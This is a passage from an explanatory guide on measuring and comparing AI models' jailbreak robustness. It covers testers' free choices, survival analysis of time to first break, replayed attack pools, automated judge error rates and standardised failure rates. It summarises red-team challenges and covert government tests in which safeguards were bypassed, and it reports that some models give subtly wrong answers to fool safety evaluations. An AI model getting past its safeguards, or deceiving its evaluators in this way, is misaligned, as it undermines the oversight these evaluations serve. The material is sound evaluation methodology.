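Unlike attack software, which makes as many attempts as its instructions specify, human testers decide what to attack and when to give up. Suppose testers have 100 hours to attack Strict and Permissive and may divide the time as they like. Each success on one of the agreed harms counts as a break.

| Invented example | Hours | Breaks | Breaks per hour |
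|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Permissive | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |

Strict had 8 breaks in 80 hours and Permissive had 4 in 20, so Strict has twice as many breaks but Permissive has twice the hourly rate. The hourly rate is the better measure because testers should find more breaks in 80 hours than in 20. But it is fair only if every hour is equally productive. Suppose the testers met the easiest goals first, so that 5 of Strict's 8 breaks came in the first 20 hours. Over the first 20 hours on each model, Strict's rate would be 0.25 breaks per hour and Permissive's 0.20, making Strict the worse of the two again. Testers can compare the first 20 hours only if they logged when each break happened.

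### How free choice changes the figures

Testers who choose which models to attack can spend more hours on some than on others. If they earn money for every break, they will go where they expect to succeed soonest, while a bonus for being first to break a model draws them towards models nobody has broken. A newly released model also attracts curious testers. These choices distort the total number of breaks, but not necessarily the number of breaks per hour.

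Other choices affect how much testers achieve in an hour. Testers improve with practice, so someone who attacks Strict on Monday and Permissive on Tuesday has an extra day of practice when they attack Permissive. Testers may also try different goals on different models.

The wording of refusals can also affect how long testers spend with each model. Suppose Strict refuses in one curt line, while Permissive explains what it can't help with and suggests an alternative. A tester may abandon Strict after 15 minutes but keep talking to Permissive for three hours. If most breaks come after an hour or more, the short sessions add to Strict's testing hours but produce almost no breaks, so its hourly break rate falls even if its safeguards are no better.

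Testers also tend to stop once they have succeeded. If ten testers each break both models once and then stop, each model has ten recorded breaks, even if each break took five hours on Strict and ten minutes on Permissive.

### What attackers chose in the 2025 challenge

Data from the public challenge that Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025 show several of these effects. The organisers kept many conditions the same across models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the later paper on the challenge, describes 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a harmful goal and detailed success criteria. Participants saw the 22 models only under code names. Automated judges ruled on submissions first, and participants could appeal to experts from the institute.

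The nearly 2,000 participants chose which models and behaviours to attack, how to attack them and when to move on. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded total breaks, speed and being first to break a particular model on a particular behaviour. Gray Swan also offered prizes for flagging over-refusals, so some participants had a reason to spend time on harmless requests.

The paper reports that attackers met every goal on every model, which the totals of 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks don't show on their own. All 22 models therefore tie at 100% on goals met. Gray Swan ranked them by breaks per chat instead.

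| Model | Chats | Breaks | Breaks per chat | Rank by fewest breaks | Rank by lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 8 | 4 |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% | 1 | 6 |
| "Orion" (developer undisclosed) | 35,350 | 1,640 | 4.64% | 3 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 22 | 22 |

OpenAI's o3 and the model code-named Orion joined towards the end, so fewer people attacked them. Orion ranks third for safety by number of breaks, but eighteenth by break rate.

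Participants had more chats with the models that were hardest to break than with the easiest ones. Apart from the two late arrivals, the three models with the lowest rates each received between 98,000 and 119,000 chats, while the three with the highest rates each received between 57,000 and 77,000. The prize rules probably explain this. The overall leaderboard counted unique breaks, and its top five participants had exactly 924 each, which is 44 behaviours times 21 models. Repeating a goal on the same model apparently earned nothing on that leaderboard, so participants had to move on to models where they had not yet met it.

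Dividing by chats corrects for how many chats each model received, but not for who was attacking or what they were trying to achieve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that o3's late entry may have inflated its rate. The likely reason is that participants had by then practised for weeks and collected attacks that had worked on other models. The next models above and below o3 had rates of 2.44% and 2.56%, so a small inflation would be enough to change its rank.

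The choice of behaviours could matter more. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through material it reads while doing a task, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. (Both figures exceed the 3.4% for all chats, so the paper must have averaged them differently, but the contrast is still informative.) If two models both had these rates, but indirect attacks made up 30% of the sessions on one and 10% on the other, their overall attack success rates would be 12.1% and 7.8%.

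A chat is also an unreliable measure of effort because it may take one message or a whole afternoon, so breaks per chat can't replace breaks per hour.

### Measuring the time to the first break

Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle a similar problem, in which some patients leave a trial before it ends. In red-teaming, the equivalent of a patient is a session in which one tester attacks one model until the first break or until the tester stops. The tester records the hours spent attacking (the hours at risk) and whether the session ended in a break. A session without a break is a censored observation, since we know only that a break would have taken longer than the time recorded.

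Suppose 20 testers each attack one of two invented models, Strict or Permissive, with ten testers per model and a limit of eight hours per session. On Strict, four testers quit after one hour and one quits after five, three break the model after two, four and six hours, and two try for the full eight hours without success. On Permissive, four break the model after one, three, five and seven hours, and the other six try for the full eight hours without success. Testers therefore break Strict in 30% of sessions and Permissive in 40%. In these percentages, a tester who quit Strict after one hour counts the same as one who tried for all eight and failed.

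The Kaplan-Meier curve uses each session only for the hours it lasted. It estimates the share of sessions that would still be without a break after t hours:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product covers every time up to t at which a break happened. At each of those times, dᵢ is the number of breaks and nᵢ is the number of sessions still running just before. Six sessions were still running on Strict just before the break at two hours, which leaves 5/6, or 83%. Five were running just before the break at four hours, so we multiply by 4/5 and get 67%. Three were running just before the break at six hours, so we multiply by 2/3 and get 44%.

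| Hours worked (invented example) | Strict: sessions running | Strict: share unbroken | Permissive: sessions running | Permissive: share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 6 | 83% | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 5 | 83% | 9 | 80% |
| 4 | 5 | 67% | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 67% | 8 | 70% |
| 6 | 3 | 44% | 7 | 70% |
| 7 | 2 | 44% | 7 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 44% | 6 | 60% |

The estimated chance of a break within eight hours is now 56% for Strict and 40% for Permissive, the reverse of the order we got from counting sessions. The median time to a break is six hours for Strict. Permissive has no median yet, because its curve never falls to 50%.

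A hazard ratio reduces the two curves to one number. The hazard is the rate at which breaks happen among sessions that have not yet had one, and the ratio is one model's hazard divided by the other's. If each hazard is constant, we can estimate it as breaks divided by hours at risk. Strict had 3 breaks in 37 hours and Permissive had 4 in 64, so the ratio of Strict's hazard to Permissive's is 1.30. The Cox model, the usual method, allows the hazards to change over time as long as their ratio stays the same, and it gives about 1.37. With only seven breaks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 6, so we can't tell from these sessions which model is easier to break.

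A single ratio can also mislead when it changes over time. One model might fail within minutes against well-known attacks but resist well after that, while another resists the well-known attacks but fails against a patient tester. Their curves would cross, and it is better to publish both than to report an average that hides the difference.

This analysis assumes uninformative stopping: testers who stop at a given hour would have been as likely to succeed later as those who continue. The assumption is reasonable when a session ends because the building closes or the tester falls ill, but it fails when testers leave because they can tell they are unlikely to succeed. Strict's true failure rate is 30%, not 56%, if none of the five testers who quit would have broken it within eight hours, and 80% if all five would have. Permissive's 40% doesn't depend on this assumption because nobody quit early,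 and it falls within Strict's range.

Stopping early can also be a sign that a tester was close to succeeding, since someone who has almost broken Strict might save the attack for a model with a larger prize. Account suspensions should be handled separately because they are one of the service's defences. If the threat model gives the attacker a single account, a session that ends in suspension should count as unbroken for all eight hours. Treating it as an ordinary early exit would make the service look weaker than it is.

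### The UK institute's timings

In its own testing, the UK's AI Security Institute judges a model's safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, which gets past them across a range of harmful requests. The jailbreak must also produce a high rate of compliance, so one harmful reply isn't enough. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to break two models released six months apart.

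Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the earlier model took about 10 minutes and the later one over seven hours. The team used a public attack it already knew on the earlier model, so the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent discovering that attack. The team had presumably also become more skilled in the intervening six months, so the seven hours would understate how much harder the later model was.

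The 40-fold difference applies to biological misuse. Davies says that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, a 30-fold gap. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which sounds much broader than a result for one kind of harm on two models.

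Davies also reports that the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break, but calls time a "pretty rough metric". If each figure comes from one search, some large differences could be due to chance alone. If two models were equally hard to break and the chance of success were the same in every minute, single timings of each would still differ by a factor of 42 (the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes) or more in about one comparison in 21. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 40-fold gap, but the tenfold gap between providers is weaker evidence of a real difference, because equally hard models would show a gap that large almost a fifth of the time. The institute says its report is not meant to compare specific models or developers.

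Davies's team had broken every model it had tried by the time of the talk, so it had no censored results. FAR.AI had some in July 2026, when it measured the cost of attacks instead of the hours they took. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. This kind of test gives only a lower limit on the cost of breaking the latter two, so it can't be used to rank one above the other.

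### The time limit in GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and made public a month later, says that every platform produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours. Investigators gave two platforms a scenario about an explosive device and two a scenario about the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in every test, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

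Under GAO's stopping rule, described in Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), each test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. This gave every platform the same maximum testing time. If two platforms had produced no such information in 24 hours, a reader would at least have known that neither result came from an investigator giving up early.

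But none of the tests came near the limit, so it did not affect the results. A result of "under 12 hours" could mean one hour on one platform and eleven on another. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Setting the same limit for every platform does not adjust for those differences, nor does reporting every result as "under 12 hours".

The limit also didn't fix the number or content of the attempts. According to Brinsa, the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised based on each system's replies. They started on free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. Paying may also have changed how Grok moderated their messages, because its developer told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for paying US customers.

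Random assignment kept GAO from choosing a scenario to suit a platform, but GAO tested each platform on only one scenario. If an explosives test had taken ten hours and a grid test two, either the platform or the scenario could have explained the difference. Testing all four platforms on both scenarios would have taken eight tests instead of four, and each test would have needed several repetitions to distinguish differences between platforms from luck. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. GAO did not publish a ranking, and it identified the platforms in its results only by letter. Its tests are good evidence that a persistent person could get past the safeguards on each of these services last spring, but they don't show which service's safeguards were hardest to get past.

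### Assigning people, hours and goals

Organisers who do want a ranking have to take most of these choices away from the attackers. The most important step is to assign attackers to models at random, since otherwise the most skilled may all sign up for the model with the best reputation. With 20 attackers, the organiser can pair those with similar past performance and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair attacks Strict.

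Giving the models code names helps prevent testers from trying harder against a company they dislike. An experienced tester may still recognise a model from its style or its refusals. Asking all testers at the end to guess which model they attacked will show how well the code names concealed the models' identities.

A crossover design has every tester attack both models, which removes differences in skill between the two groups. Half the testers start with Strict and half with Permissive. Let s and p be the average number of breaks per session on Strict and Permissive without practice, and let g be the extra breaks that come from having attacked the other model first. Permissive's lead in breaks is then

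Strict first: (p + g) − s

Permissive first: p − (s + g)

The average of the two is p − s, and the effect of practice has disappeared.

Having half the testers start with each model works only if practice helps equally in both directions, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks that had worked on more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Suppose testers without prior practice would break Strict 2 times and Permissive 3 times, and that practice on Strict adds 2 breaks on Permissive but practice on Permissive adds none on Strict. Permissive would then have 3 more breaks than Strict among testers who start with Strict, and 1 more among the others. The average of 2 is double the true difference. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem but discards half the data. Using different goals in the second session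 keeps the data and can limit what carries over.

Fixed hours prevent testers from ending a session early because a model refuses curtly. The organiser should pay testers for their time, offer the same bonus on both models and decide in advance what happens after a tester breaks a model. In a study of time to first break, the clock stops at that break. In a study of how many goals testers can meet, they move on to the next goal on an assigned list and keep working until the time runs out.

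Testers also need to spend the same number of hours on each model within each category of harm. If breaks kept coming at the pace of Davies's timings, ten hours on biological requests would yield two breaks, while ten hours on the other categories would yield 60 on the same model. An analyst can reweight the results by category afterwards, but only if testers spent enough time in every category on both models.

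Testers should log every session, including those they abandon, and record the model, the goal, the active hours and the reason for stopping. The reasons help an analyst judge which sessions ended for causes unrelated to the attack's chance of success. Without the abandoned sessions, the records would consist largely of successes and would undercount the hours spent attacking.

These controls can weaken the attacks. People who have to spend eight hours on a model that bores them may not attack it very hard, and a paid panel of 20 won't be as inventive as 2,000 people competing for prizes. An assigned panel is therefore better than an open competition for comparing models, but worse for discovering attacks.

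### Replaying old attacks on new models

Organisers can save human time by collecting existing attacks and replaying them on other models. This favours the other models, because the attackers adjusted their wording until it worked on the original model, and a collection of successful attacks leaves out those that failed there.

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally hard to break. Testers collect 50 successful attacks on A and replay them on both models. On A, 40 (80%) work again, and the other 10 fail because A's responses vary and those attacks had succeeded partly by luck. On B, 20 (40%) work. B looks safer because it fails half as often, but testers would have found the opposite if they had collected the attacks on B.

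Using equal numbers of attacks against each model removes this advantage. With 50 attacks written against A and 50 against B, each model fails on 40 of the attacks written against it and 20 of the others, so both have a failure rate of 60%. But a third model, C, that is just as hard to break would fail on only 40% if none of the attacks in the pool were written against it. A new model can therefore seem to be an improvement only because nobody has attacked it yet.

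The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the organisers built from the 2025 challenge, draws its attacks in nearly this way. They sampled up to five high-quality attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, which gave them 4,700 of a possible 4,840. Having many source models helps, because when 22 models supply equal shares, each model's own attacks make up less than 5% of the pool. With the success rates invented above, C's advantage would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 2.

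The organisers also ran the benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the challenge. Any advantage this gave the two models was probably small, because the pool of attacks was so broad and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In a smaller pool, these shared weaknesses can bias a comparison. Someone comparing just two models could use only attacks written against other models. But if most of those other models come from one of the two developers, the attacks will be better suited to that developer's model.

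A pool of attacks also becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. The organisers planned to release test cases publicly but keep the leaderboard private and update it through future competitions, to prevent developers from fitting their models to known attacks. Gray Swan also gave the full set of attacks from the challenge to the laboratories that co-sponsored it, so that they could evaluate their next models. If a sponsor also trains on those attacks, replaying them may make its next model look more robust than it is, relative to a model from a competitor that never received them. Testers can check for this by giving people equal time to write new attacks on each model.

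## Checking whether the judge errs equally on every model

Even when two models face the same goals, the same attacks and equally persistent attackers, the comparison can be wrong if the judge deciding which attacks succeeded errs differently on each model. The failure rates on the agreed harms, 4% for Strict and 6% for Permissive, both depend on a judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly flagged about two more harmless responses per hundred on Permissive than on Strict, those errors alone would explain the gap.

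### How judge errors change a measured rate

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a harmless response as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

Let α again be the true attack success rate. Out of 100 attempts, 100α succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The other 100(1 − α) fail, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two and dividing by 100 gives

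expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the expected measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Most of the judge's errors on the first model are missed successes, while most on the second are failed attacks counted as successes.

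False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because the judge could then wrongly flag almost every response as a failure. Suppose Strict and Permissive both truly fail on 4% of goals and the judge's TPR is 90% on both, but its FPR is 1% on Strict and 5% on Permissive.

Strict: 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.96 = 4.6%

Permissive: 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 8.4%

Permissive looks almost twice as vulnerable as Strict, but more than half of its recorded failures are false positives. Many people would be pleased with this judge, because it classifies about 99% of Strict's responses and 95% of Permissive's correctly. If Strict's true rate were 5% instead of 4%, its measured rate would be about 5.5%, and the judge would still rank Permissive as more vulnerable when Strict actually was.

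Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. If neither model ever failed and the judge's errors were independent, a best-of-50 test would still show failure rates of 39% for Strict and 92% for Permissive. Real errors probably recur on similar responses, which would make the inflation smaller. But in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, an attack based on many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterward.

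### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Strict, this is (4.56% − 1%) / 0.89, and for Permissive it is (8.4% − 5%) / 0.85. Both come to 4%.

That works perfectly because we invented the error rates. A real tester has to estimate them by comparing the judge with people on a sample of responses, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, with p for the measured rate, it is

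[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The judge scores n responses, and people label m₀ unsuccessful and m₁ successful attacks to estimate its error rates. If n is 1,000 for Permissive, the 95% interval around 4% would run from 2.0% to 6.0% if we knew the error rates exactly, but from 0% to 9.2% if we estimated them from 100 labelled attacks of each kind.

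Uncertainty about the FPR causes about 85% of the variance in the second case, and uncertainty about the TPR causes almost none. Labelling 1,000 harmless responses instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 1.5% to 6.5%, while labelling more successful attacks would hardly help. Lee and colleagues provide a method for dividing the labelling between the two kinds of response, and small adjustments to the interval for samples of limited size.

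Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves money, but it can distort the comparison more than no correction would if the errors depend on which model wrote the response. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the proportion of harmful responses changes, but this requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether a response is harmful. If a tester averages the two FPRs and uses 3% for both models, the corrected rates become 1.8% for Strict and 6.2% for Permissive. The gap grows from 3.8 points to 4.4, when it should have disappeared.

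Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with exam questions instead of attacks. The judges marked two models' answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using shared error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which did better on biology. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

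Some researchers instead multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are successful attacks. In the invented example, precision on Permissive is 43%, which reduces the measured rate from 8.4% to 3.6%. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the successful attacks the judge missed. Precision also changes with the true success rate, so a tester can't apply the precision measured on an easily attacked model to a robust one.

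### Why refusal style matters

Short refusals are the easiest responses to judge because they contain only a familiar phrase. Refusals with explanations are easier to misread because they have to mention the dangerous subject and may go on to discuss a safer one. Stanford AIMS Lab gives terse and verbose refusals as an example of differences between models' outputs that can make a judge's errors unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge both often counted Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, a mistake the judges rarely made on other models.

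Safe partial answers are even harder to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Asked for the specifications of a circuit for setting off fireworks remotely, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases could easily misclassify a high-level answer. A better judge has to decide whether the answer contains enough detail to be harmful, and it will have to do so more often for a model that rarely refuses outright.

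The first sentence of a response can also mislead a judge. Some responses agree to help but then supply nothing harmful, while others apologise and then give full instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful response often changed the verdict of general-purpose models acting as judges. A model that usually opens with an apology could therefore look safer than one that gives the same harmful help without apologising. Gao also found that a classifier trained for the task flagged too many responses as harmful, while the share of harmful responses missed by general-purpose judges varied widely from judge to judge.

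Confident but useless answers cause the opposite problem. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or harmless in practice. A judge without expert knowledge will probably count this as a successful attack. This behavior varies unpredictably even among models in the same family, so a judge that worked well on one version may not work well on the next.

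*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most direct evidence on how a judge's reliability depends on the target model. The study collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

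These figures exaggerate how bad judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the hard cases. They considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, so that first judge was unreliable too. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The study can't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

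Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently disagreed with the people. They may have learned the same misleading cues, so agreement between automated judges is weak evidence that they are right.

### The difference between complying and causing harm

A model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. It counted the last three levels as harmful, and its labellers judged the model's willingness to comply, not whether its answer was correct. Malicious code that wouldn't run could therefore count as harmful. This is a reasonable measure of whether a safeguard held, but a poor one of how much an attacker gained.

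Yuan and colleagues measured harm separately by having a reasoning model grade each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm, based on how bad the consequences could be and how likely they were. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from OpenAI's o3 were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. If each model had given 100 unsafe responses, their failure counts would be equal, but about 43 of o3's responses would be moderately or highly harmful, compared with about 15 of GPT-5 Thinking's.

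The automated grades may contain errors, and the two models differ in much more than their safety training. But when OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, the one trained on safe completions also failed less severely. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and they rated o3's responses clearly unsafe twice as often as GPT-5 Thinking's.

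The model's ability matters too, because an attacker gains little from a model that is willing to help but gives wrong answers. Jailbreaks can themselves make answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured losses of up to 91% in the usefulness of a jailbroken model's answers. It found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much usefulness was lost, and more capable models did not lose less.

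Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's Claude models on five science benchmarks using 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One reason is that some jailbreaks disguise the request, and weaker models often can't decipher it.

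Suppose attackers get two hypothetical models to comply on 6% of goals each. The weaker model normally answers correctly 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. If the weaker model loses the same share of its performance as Haiku did, and the stronger one the same share as Opus, attackers get correct harmful help on 2.4% of goals from the weaker model and 5.0% from the stronger one, about twice as much at the same compliance rate.

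Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for harmful tasks, so the performance losses on real projects could be quite different. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to do by itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may sometimes weaken capable models, but a tester shouldn't count on that effect as a safeguard.

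### What FAR.AI found when it checked its judge

FAR.AI validated the judge behind its July 2026 ranking in unusual detail. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal and how many harmful elements it includes from a checklist written for that goal. A response counts as a successful attack only if all three scores are high enough. The checklist score ignores harmless information to avoid penalising safe partial answers.

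Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses from four models. The judge's verdicts matched the final labels on 89.0% of the responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

| Model | Unsuccessful attacks wrongly flagged | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |
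| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | None in the sample to miss |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0.0%) | None in the sample to miss |

FAR.AI concludes that these errors don't affect relative comparisons. This is probably right for the widest gaps. People read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful attacks, so the judge can't have missed frequent failures on those two models.

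Comparisons between models with similar failure rates are less reliable. The 95% interval for Gemini's false positive rate runs from 1.8% to 11.2%, which is too wide to show whether the judge really errs at a different rate on Gemini. An error of this size would hardly affect FAR.AI's ranking, which counts jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. But it could easily change the order of robust models in a table of average success rates, because their true rates may be only a few per cent.

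Missed successes are a bigger problem for a ranking with a 75% threshold. If a jailbreak truly works on 95% of goals and the judge misses 18% of successes, the measured rate is about 78% and the jailbreak counts. If the judge misses 24%, the measured rate is about 72% and it doesn't. Gemini's interval for missed successes runs from 16.8% to 34.8%, so the validation can't exclude a difference that large between two models. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes. Were those misses spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological goal would measure only about 67%. (They can't have been spread evenly, since FAR.AI did find some biological jailbreaks that passed the threshold on Grok 4.3.)

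The miss rates also depend on how FAR.AI chose the responses. For Gemini and Grok, the team balanced the sample between responses that the judge had flagged as successful attacks and responses that it hadn't. According to the final labels, 21 of the 104 unflagged Gemini responses were successful attacks. If the judge flags only 20% of Gemini's responses in the full test, the unflagged ones should get much more weight than they had in the sample, and the miss rate rises from 24.7% to about 46%. The similar miss rates on Gemini and Grok are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the judge errs equally on both models.

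Without seeing either verdict, FAR.AI's reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed. They sided with the judge on 18, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. They did not recheck the responses on which the judge and the labeller agreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain in the data. Only one of the four models in the main ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in the validation sample. The other three are newer than the models whose responses people labelled, and may refuse in a different style.

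### Labelling a sample from every model

To find out whether a judge errs equally on every model, a tester should have people label a random sample of each model's responses under one written definition of success. The labellers should see the goal and the response, but not the model's name or the judge's verdict. Mixing the models' responses together helps hide which model wrote each one.

The sample must include responses that the judge didn't flag, because otherwise the tester can't find the successful attacks it missed. When attacks rarely succeed, a random sample contains few successes. At a true rate of 4%, a sample of 300 responses would have about 12. The tester can get more by labeling a larger share of the flagged responses, as long as the analysis weights the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of all responses.

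The tester should then report the TPR and FPR for each model under each type of attack, with the number of labels behind each rate. Some attacks confuse a model into producing nonsense, which judges may mistake for harmful text. If the tester pools the attacks, they could attribute judge errors to the model when the attack caused them.

Labellers should also grade how much harm each response could do, using a scale like the one from Yuan and colleagues, and experts should check the accuracy of technical answers. Publishing the share of responses at each grade shows whether two models with similar failure rates produce similarly harmful responses.

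Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's many cheap verdicts with the few expensive human labels. It starts with the judge's average over all its verdicts and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled sample:

corrected rate = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of Permissive's responses and flags 84, or 8.4%. People label another 300, chosen at random, and find 12 successes, while the judge flags 25 of the same 300. The average difference is −13/300, or −4.3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4.1%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the TPR or FPR. The same formula works for average harm grades if people and the judge use the same scale.

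The method doesn't always beat using the human labels alone. Its variance is roughly the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 1,000, plus the variance of the differences divided by 300. On Permissive, the judge makes so many false positives that the second part is large. A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler recommends considering, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the error rates assumed above, the results and their 95% margins are:

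| Method (invented example) | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| 300 human labels alone | 4.0% ± 2.2 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9% ± 1.8 | 4.1% ± 3.0 |
| PPI++ | 4.0% ± 1.5 | 4.0% ± 1.9 |

Even with the best weighting, the judge's 1,000 verdicts on Permissive only reduce the margin from 2.2 points to 1.9. A tester who discovers this after labelling a pilot sample would do better to spend the remaining money on a better judge or more human labels than on thousands more verdicts from the same judge.

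## Adjusting the rates and stating the uncertainty

Strict's overall failure rate of 6% and Permissive's 38% depend on the mix of requests in the list, which is half agreed harms and half contested requests. A list with fewer contested requests would have brought the two rates much closer together. Statisticians face the same problem when they compare death rates in two towns, because a town with many old people can have a higher overall death rate even if its rate is lower at every age. They calculate a death rate for each age group and then average those rates using the same mix of ages for both towns, a method called direct standardization.

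### One set of weights for every model

In red-teaming, strata of goals take the place of age groups. If rₖ is a model's failure rate in stratum k and wₖ is the weight on that stratum, then

standardized rate = Σ wₖ × rₖ

The weights add up to 1 and are the same for every model. Strict failed on 4% of the agreed harms and 8% of the contested requests, while Permissive failed on 6% and 70%.

| Weight on agreed : contested (invented example) | Strict | Permissive |
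|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 6.0% | 38.0% |
| 90 : 10 | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| 100 : 0 | 4.0% | 6.0% |

In the middle row, for example, Permissive's rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 70%, or 12.4%.

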